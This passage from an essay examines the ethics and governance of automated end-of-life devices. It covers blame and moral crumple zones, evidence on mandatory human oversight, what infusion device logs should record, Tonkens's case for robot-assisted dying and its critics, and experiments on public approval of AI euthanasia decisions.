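The family may not sue, because courts usually award little for brief suffering and a dying patient has few future earnings to lose. Eleven minutes of distress might not count as an injury under the new directive. Fear of paying damages is therefore a weak incentive to improve end-of-life machines, and hospitals need to investigate such incidents even when nobody claims compensation.

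### The moral crumple zone

The nurse's legal defence may not protect her from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in her position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it.

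*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, supports part of the argument. People read about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. They put more blame on whichever had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. The failed pump case also involves two apparent failures, so the nurse could be blamed more than the pump, although the experiments asked ordinary people about cars, not judges about hospitals.

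Prosecutors may also pursue only the person closest to the harm. In 2022, a Tennessee jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide after she took the wrong drug from an automated cabinet and a patient died. Her defence argued that problems with the hospital's systems often forced staff to override the cabinet. The state did not charge the hospital. But Vaught had missed several warnings, so she had a much better chance of preventing the death than the nurse with the failed pump.

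The main objection to Elish's argument is that patients need a named person to be responsible. Without one, each person may assume somebody else is responsible, as the doctor and nurse did in one version of the grimacing patient's case. A family also needs someone who can explain what happened and change the treatment.

In *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) expect surgeons to operate less and oversee more as robots become more autonomous. They reject making the robot itself responsible, and want a framework that sets out who is responsible for what, so that no party carries a disproportionate share.

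The best answer is to keep the named clinician but limit what they are responsible for. A nurse can fairly be responsible for responding sensibly to alarms, but not for a staffing level that makes a quick response impossible. She should be able to refuse another automated pump if she cannot supervise it. A manager should then have to record a decision to send help or accept the risk, so that the manager's name is also on record before any harm occurs.

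### Does mandatory oversight work?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that people usually cannot do the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review of both. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* criticizes Article 14 on similar grounds and claims there is no evidence that human oversight works.

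Newer experiments support Green's concern. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one, so having a person make the final decision did not reliably remove the discrimination.

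But the claim that there is no evidence is too strong. In the tissue-pulling experiment described earlier, handing difficult attempts to a person doubled the success rate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

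This gives hospitals a reason to divide oversight by task. A nurse is probably better than a brain-wave monitor at judging whether a patient is suffering, so her judgment should improve the result. She is probably worse at noticing a small drift in the infusion rate, where a second automatic monitor would be a better safeguard. These are inferences, because few of the experiments resembled bedside care. A hospital could check them by including in its takeover drills some faults that trigger no alarm.

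### What a device log should record

Investigators can divide responsibility fairly only if they can reconstruct what happened. The table sets out what they would need for the failed pump.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Software version, target and limits, with the name of whoever set them | What had someone told the pump to do? |
| Sensor readings and signal quality | What could the pump detect? |
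| Every change in rate, with the reason | Why did it act? |
| Faults, power failures and changes of mode | When did automatic control end, and what replaced it? |
| Each alarm's time, wording and destination | Who could have known? |
| Each acknowledgement, override, halt and restart, with the user's name | Who responded, and what did they do? |
| Symptom scores, bedside observations and separate doses | How was the patient? |
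| Staff on duty, their patients and other active alarms | Could anyone have come sooner? |

A typical pump can record most of the technical entries but not staffing. Investigators who have only its log will see that the nurse took 25 minutes to arrive, but not that she was lifting another patient off the floor. A very precise log could therefore worsen the "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over. The hospital should save the staff rota and the other devices' alarms along with the pump's log, and keep all the clocks synchronised, since a ten-minute difference could make a prompt response look negligent.

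Even a complete log can't show whether the nurse heard an alarm, only that it reached her handset. An acknowledgement proves only that someone pressed a button under her login. Investigators still need to interview the staff, preferably before anyone shows them the log, because seeing it could influence what they remember.

For an assisted-dying device, the log should also contain each question as the patient saw it, the eye movements that the software registered as an answer, any failed or cancelled attempts, and the exact time the infusion started. Someone outside the team that built or operated the device should hold a copy that nobody can alter.

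The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for any of these records. In England, a family usually has three years to bring a negligence claim, and the health service normally keeps adult hospital records for eight. Article 26 already requires hospitals to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, but only logs under their control. A hospital should therefore secure access to the manufacturer's logs in the purchase contract and keep them for as long as the patient's notes.

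## Whether a machine should carry out a life-ending act

Supervision, stop controls and liability rules can make a life-ending machine safer, but using it could still be wrong even if a hospital has all of these in place and working properly. Whether it is wrong depends partly on what the machine does. Italy's AICO only carries out the patient's command, whereas the planned version of Sarco would also assess the patient's mental capacity, and a robot could in principle go further and administer the substance itself. An argument that justifies using one of these machines may not justify using the others.

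### Tonkens's argument

The bioethicist Ryan Tonkens (2015) defends using robots to help patients who want to die. His chapter, *Ethics of robotic assisted dying*, appears in *Machine Medical Ethics*, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015). The robot he imagines would take over most of the doctor's role. It would explain the diagnosis and options, assess whether the patient understands and consents, check that the patient can take the substance, contact the next of kin, and prescribe or hand over the means. The patient would still perform the final act.

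His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Physician-assisted suicide is permissible under strict conditions, such as a terminal illness and a sound request.
2. Developing robots to care for patients is permissible, and helping a patient to die is sometimes part of care.
3. A robot could do this work safely and effectively, which includes recognising who is eligible.
4. Using a robot adds no moral problem to those that care robots and human assistance already raise.
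5. A robot may therefore assist eligible patients who ask for help.

Tonkens assumes the first three premises. He calls the third an open empirical issue, and accepts that if the robot were unsafe or ineffective, that would be a very good reason to abandon the idea.

Most of the chapter defends the fourth premise, using the common medical ethics principles of respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The robot would apply the same eligibility rules as a doctor and could not overrule a patient who changed their mind. It would have no prejudice or fatigue, and would keep to the legal waiting period, which busy or reluctant doctors often exceed. It would not gradually accept more kinds of patient, because people would first have to change its program. This holds for fixed rules, but software that learned from past decisions could widen its criteria without anyone intending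 it.

Tonkens also considers an objection from the debate on military robots, that killing by a machine with no understanding of death violates human dignity. He replies that the patient, unlike a soldier, wants to die and has asked for help, so the robot only has to establish that the patient understands how serious the request is. Consent answers much of the objection, but only if the robot correctly judges whether the patient has given it. A patient having second thoughts may need someone who notices the hesitation and asks about it.

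The argument's defence of dignity depends partly on the patient causing the death, which would not be true if a robot gave an injection. The four principles also leave out accountability, and a robot cannot answer for a mistaken approval as a doctor can.

### Can a machine tell who is eligible?

Tonkens writes that a robot functioning optimally would not refuse anyone who qualified or kill anyone who did not want to die. This is true by definition, so it doesn't indicate how often a real robot would make mistakes. He suggests testing prototypes on people who pretend to seek help dying and do not take what the robot prescribes. Such tests could show whether the robot follows the procedure, but they would show less about whether it can detect coercion or depression, because a frightened patient may hide the signs that an actor is scripted to show.

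Even an accurate assessor would make some fatal errors. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask for help, 900 of them are eligible, and each assessor correctly judges 95% of the eligible people and 95% of the ineligible people.

| Who has to approve | Eligible people approved | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot alone | 855 | 45 | 5 |
| The robot and a doctor whose errors are independent | About 812 | About 88 | 0.25 on average |
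| The robot and a doctor who always accepts its answer | 855 | 45 | 5 |

An independent second opinion cuts the expected number of wrongful approvals per 4,000 requests from 20 to one, but nearly doubles the number of eligible people refused. The doctor has to reach a judgement before seeing the robot's, because automation bias could otherwise turn the second arrangement into the third. The calculation also assumes that someone knows who is really eligible, but psychiatrists disagree about capacity.

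A human assessor could be less than 95% accurate, and a robot could eventually be better. But nobody has shown that yet, so Tonkens's third premise remains unproven. Even people who fully accept assisted dying need that premise to reach his conclusion.

### Patients who cannot find a willing doctor

Tonkens considers access the strongest practical reason for using robots. Ronald Dworkin and other philosophers argued in 1997 that some patients have a right to a willing doctor's help, but no right to compel a doctor to give it. A patient can therefore meet every legal condition and still find nobody to help. A robot could carry out the act when doctors object on religious or moral grounds, and it could take over the task from doctors who now help despite misgivings.

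This benefit conflicts with the safeguards that Tonkens offers elsewhere in the chapter. He notes that Oregon requires more than one doctor to certify a request and suggests that the robot could be one of them, so the patient would still need at least one willing human doctor. Removing that doctor would solve the access problem, but it would also remove the independent opinion that catches most wrongful approvals. In their preface, van Rysewyk and Pontier describe the proposal as requiring specialists to be present in case the machine malfunctions, and those specialists would have to be willing too.

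Tonkens assumes that doctors who object on grounds of conscience think no patient should qualify. That may be true of them, but other doctors refuse because they doubt that a particular patient should qualify. A system designed to get around every refusal would also bypass those doubts.

There are also ways to improve access without a robot. In the Netherlands, a specialist centre has since 2012 assessed patients whose own doctors would not help. Hardes Dvorak (2025), in *Is Assisted Dying Really a Matter for Medical Regulation?*, suggests considering a more radical change, taking assisted dying out of medicine altogether, partly because health systems are already overstretched. Other trained people would then have to assess requests. They could also make mistakes, but a family could question them and a court could hold them responsible.

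### Where Jones draws the line

The theologian Chris Jones, in *Why dying can't be left to machines alone*, supports assisted dying for competent patients with adequate safeguards. He also accepts much of the technology used in end-of-life care, including software that predicts symptoms or coordinates treatment. In theory, he does not rule out a robot administering a life-ending drug. He objects to full autonomy, which he says "crosses an important moral boundary" because death is irreversible and a machine cannot bear moral responsibility. He therefore requires continuous human oversight and clear accountability.

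Jones and Tonkens disagree less about practice than their conclusions suggest, since Tonkens also expects people to remain involved. But Tonkens sees human involvement as a precaution that a sufficiently reliable machine might make unnecessary, while Jones considers it necessary however reliable the machine becomes. Tonkens thinks the distance a machine would put between doctor and patient would relieve doctors who dislike taking part. Jones worries that this distance would make doctors and patients less aware of the gravity of the decision, and that relying on machines could weaken doctors' attentiveness and empathy.

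The argument from responsibility does not by itself justify Jones's boundary. Under the tracing condition for meaningful human control, a designer or hospital manager who understood the machine could be responsible for what it did, even if no doctor approved the death. But the designer or manager would never have met the patient, and could answer for the machine's error rate without being able to explain why this patient should have died. Because the act is irreversible, it is reasonable to require someone who can explain the decision, and who must therefore examine the case before the machine starts.

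Jones also fears that health services might offer machine-assisted dying to disabled, old or poor people as a cheaper alternative to care, and that software that assesses quality of life might undervalue disabled people's lives. Doctors can share that prejudice, and a health service could also offer human-assisted dying to save money. Automation could make both problems worse by lowering the cost of each death and applying the same prejudice to every request.

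### Control without presence

Care ethics, a tradition with roots in feminist philosophy, starts from the fact that people depend on one another. Sheather (2014), in *Time to debate the ethics of robot care*, describes one version of the care-ethics objection to care robots, which the writer Thomas Wells had discussed and rejected. On this view, needing care in childhood, sickness and old age makes people more moral, so handing that care to robots could weaken the ties between them. Paying professionals to care for relatives may already have begun to weaken those ties.

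Tonkens replies that a robot need not keep anyone away from the patient, and that it could contact relatives and even require someone to be there. He adds that a patient whose only possible companion is whoever assists the death would "die alone" whether a robot or a doctor assisted. This second reply is unconvincing, because a doctor who sits with a patient who has no family keeps that patient company. The Dutch review committees expect the doctor to stay with the patient or close by, so a robot that replaced the doctor would take away the one person who was certain to be there.

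A case from California shows that people can miss human presence even when a human is fully in control. In March 2019, a robot rolled into the intensive care room of Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, and a doctor on its video screen told him he would probably die within days, the South China Morning Post reported. He died two days after arriving at the hospital. His granddaughter was with him and did not recognise the doctor, according to MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019). A nurse was in the room but stayed silent.

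Quintana's daughter said that such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine". *Bedside manner 101* (Cook, 2025) quotes the hospital's reply that the video visit followed earlier visits by doctors and did not deliver the initial diagnosis. The hospital apologised and called the incident very unusual. The ethicist Alex John London said the video call had created distance between the clinician and the family when the family needed empathy.

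A doctor made the judgement and spoke every word through the robot, which had no more autonomy than a telephone, so the daughter was wrong if she meant that a machine gave the prognosis. Her complaint was still reasonable, because the doctor could not sit beside her father or take his hand. The nurse could have done both, but she took no part in the conversation, so her presence did not make up for the doctor's absence.

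A person can also be present without controlling the decision. A robot could decide that a patient was eligible while a nurse held the patient's hand, which would satisfy some of the demand for company but leave the decision to software. For an assisted death, a hospital therefore needs to name both the clinician who makes the decision and the person who will stay with the patient. One person can fill both roles, but the hospital should not assume this, because a doctor may sign from another building and a companion may have no authority to stop the machine.

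### Objections to the act itself

For people who consider assisted dying wrong, better control does not solve the main problem. Avvenire's *I vescovi italiani* (2026) reports that the Italian bishops' national assembly declared in November 2026 that there is no "right to die", only a right to care and never to be left alone. This objection applies equally whether a doctor injects the drug, a patient presses a button or a fully autonomous robot carries out the act. The bishops want governments to expand palliative care, home care and support for families.

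The objection to a machine carrying out a life-ending act does not apply to every machine used in end-of-life care. The bishops of Campania, whose statement appears in Ottopagine's *Suicidio medicalmente assistito*, distinguish letting someone die from making them die. They accept deep sedation and consider it right to give up treatment that is too burdensome for the patient or whose risks outweigh its benefits. On that view, letting a ventilator lower its own support during a justified withdrawal of treatment would raise questions about safety and supervision, but it would not be wrong for the same reason as having a machine give a life-ending infusion.

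A commentary on AICO in the Catholic newspaper Avvenire, *La morte arriva con un battito di ciglia* (2026), objects that scientists prepared everything for "Libera's" death and left her only a glance, so that others could say she had done it herself. It argues that researchers should work on life and care instead. It also argues that the Constitutional Court's 2019 ruling protected certain helpers from punishment without giving patients a right to receive help.

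The point about the glance is serious even for supporters of assisted dying. Italian law treats the patient's final act as the difference between assisted suicide and a crime, yet engineers, nurses and a doctor did nearly all the preparation. Supporters can reply that a small movement may authorize a grave act, as a signature can, provided the patient is free to withhold it. That makes the patient's freedom to refuse more important than how much of the physical work the patient does.

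Other bishops object to making such deaths routine. In Avvenire's *I vescovi del Triveneto* (2026), the bishops of north-eastern Italy argue that organising assisted suicide through the public health service turns an exception into a service. After a laboratory certified AICO in December, Cardinal Paolo Lojudice, who leads the Tuscan bishops, said he worried that patients would no longer need a judge to use it, according to NoiTV's *Lojudice contro il macchinario per il suicidio assistito per gli immobilizzati* (2026). A supporter of assisted dying could share his concern about losing independent review and still want the device to remain available.

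### What people approve of

Psychologists have measured whether the public judges a machine's end-of-life decisions more harshly than a doctor's. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. In the basic version, participants read about a man in 2051 who had been in a coma for five years and was unlikely to wake. Either a human doctor or a robot doctor decided to withdraw life support or continue it. Participants rated six statements about the decision on a scale from 1 to 7.

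The table shows how much more they approved of the human's decision than of the machine's. If an interval includes zero, the difference could be due to chance.

| Decision | Human's advantage in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw support from a comatose patient, English-language study | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.04 |
| The same decision, Czech study | 0.52 | 0.14 to 0.90 |
| Withdraw support at a conscious patient's request | 0.29 | −0.11 to 0.70 |
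| Withdraw support from a comatose patient, both doctors highly competent | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Continue support for a comatose patient, both doctors highly competent | 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.71 |

In the first two studies, participants rated humans and robots about equally when either continued life support. They generally preferred withdrawal, but rated it lower when a robot chose it than when a human did. The effect was modest, since the combination of doctor type (human or robot) and decision explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Three further experiments separated the recommendation from the final decision. Approval of withdrawal was lowest when AI made both and highest when humans made both, so having a person approve an AI's recommendation did not fully remove the disapproval of AI involvement.

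The results for conscious patients are less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Laakasuo and colleagues state there that the difference between humans and machines disappeared for active euthanasia, in which they include lethal injection. But when a suffering patient asked for a medically assisted death, participants approved of the robot's action less than the human's, by more than 0.4 points. The difference lacked statistical significance only when the patient asked the doctor to withdraw a respirator. Even there, the interval includes differences of up to 0.70, so the study does not show that people judge the two equally.

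The team then tested whether people disapproved because they expected machines to be incompetent. Some participants read that the doctor was very precise and praised by colleagues, while others read that the doctor constantly made mistakes. When the human and the machine were both described as highly competent, the difference over withdrawing support was small enough to be due to chance. But people now preferred the human for continuing support. Beliefs about competence therefore seem to matter, but they do not explain the whole pattern.

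In the last experiment, every participant read about an AI doctor that withdrew support. Some of the AI doctors could explain how they reached the decision and others could not, and their past accuracy ranged from 77% to 97%. Being able to explain the decision raised approval by 0.21 points, the same effect as about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy. Both effects were small, and because the experiment had no human doctor for comparison, it cannot show that poor explanations cause people to judge machines more harshly than humans.

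These experiments measured what people said about imaginary patients in short written scenarios. Someone sitting beside a dying parent might react differently. Most participants came from online panels, and those who read about the comatose man did not know what he would have wanted. Laakasuo and colleagues describe the work as exploratory because none of the hypotheses they had registered in advance held up consistently.

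### Why attitudes do not settle the question

Public opinion does not determine whether a machine's action is right or wrong. If people object because they think the machine is incompetent, clinical trials could show whether they are mistaken, but greater accuracy would not resolve the objection that nobody would be responsible for the death. A low rating could reflect either objection or unfamiliarity, so researchers need to find out why people disapprove before a legislature gives their ratings much weight.

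Attitudes still matter because patients who are frightened of a service may not ask for help, and relatives may find a death harder to accept if they believe software made the decision. The patient's attitude matters most, because consent to an assisted death should cover how it happens as well as whether it does. Someone who finds a machine degrading should be able to choose a human where the law allows it. Another patient might prefer a machine because it lets them act without asking a doctor to cause their death.

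None of the experiments separated the role of deciding from the role of staying at the bedside, as Quintana's case did. Researchers could ask people who have qualified for assisted dying whether they would let a machine assess them, start the infusion or attend them without a clinician in the room. Their answers would show which human roles these patients most want to keep, though not that any of these uses of a machine is permissible.
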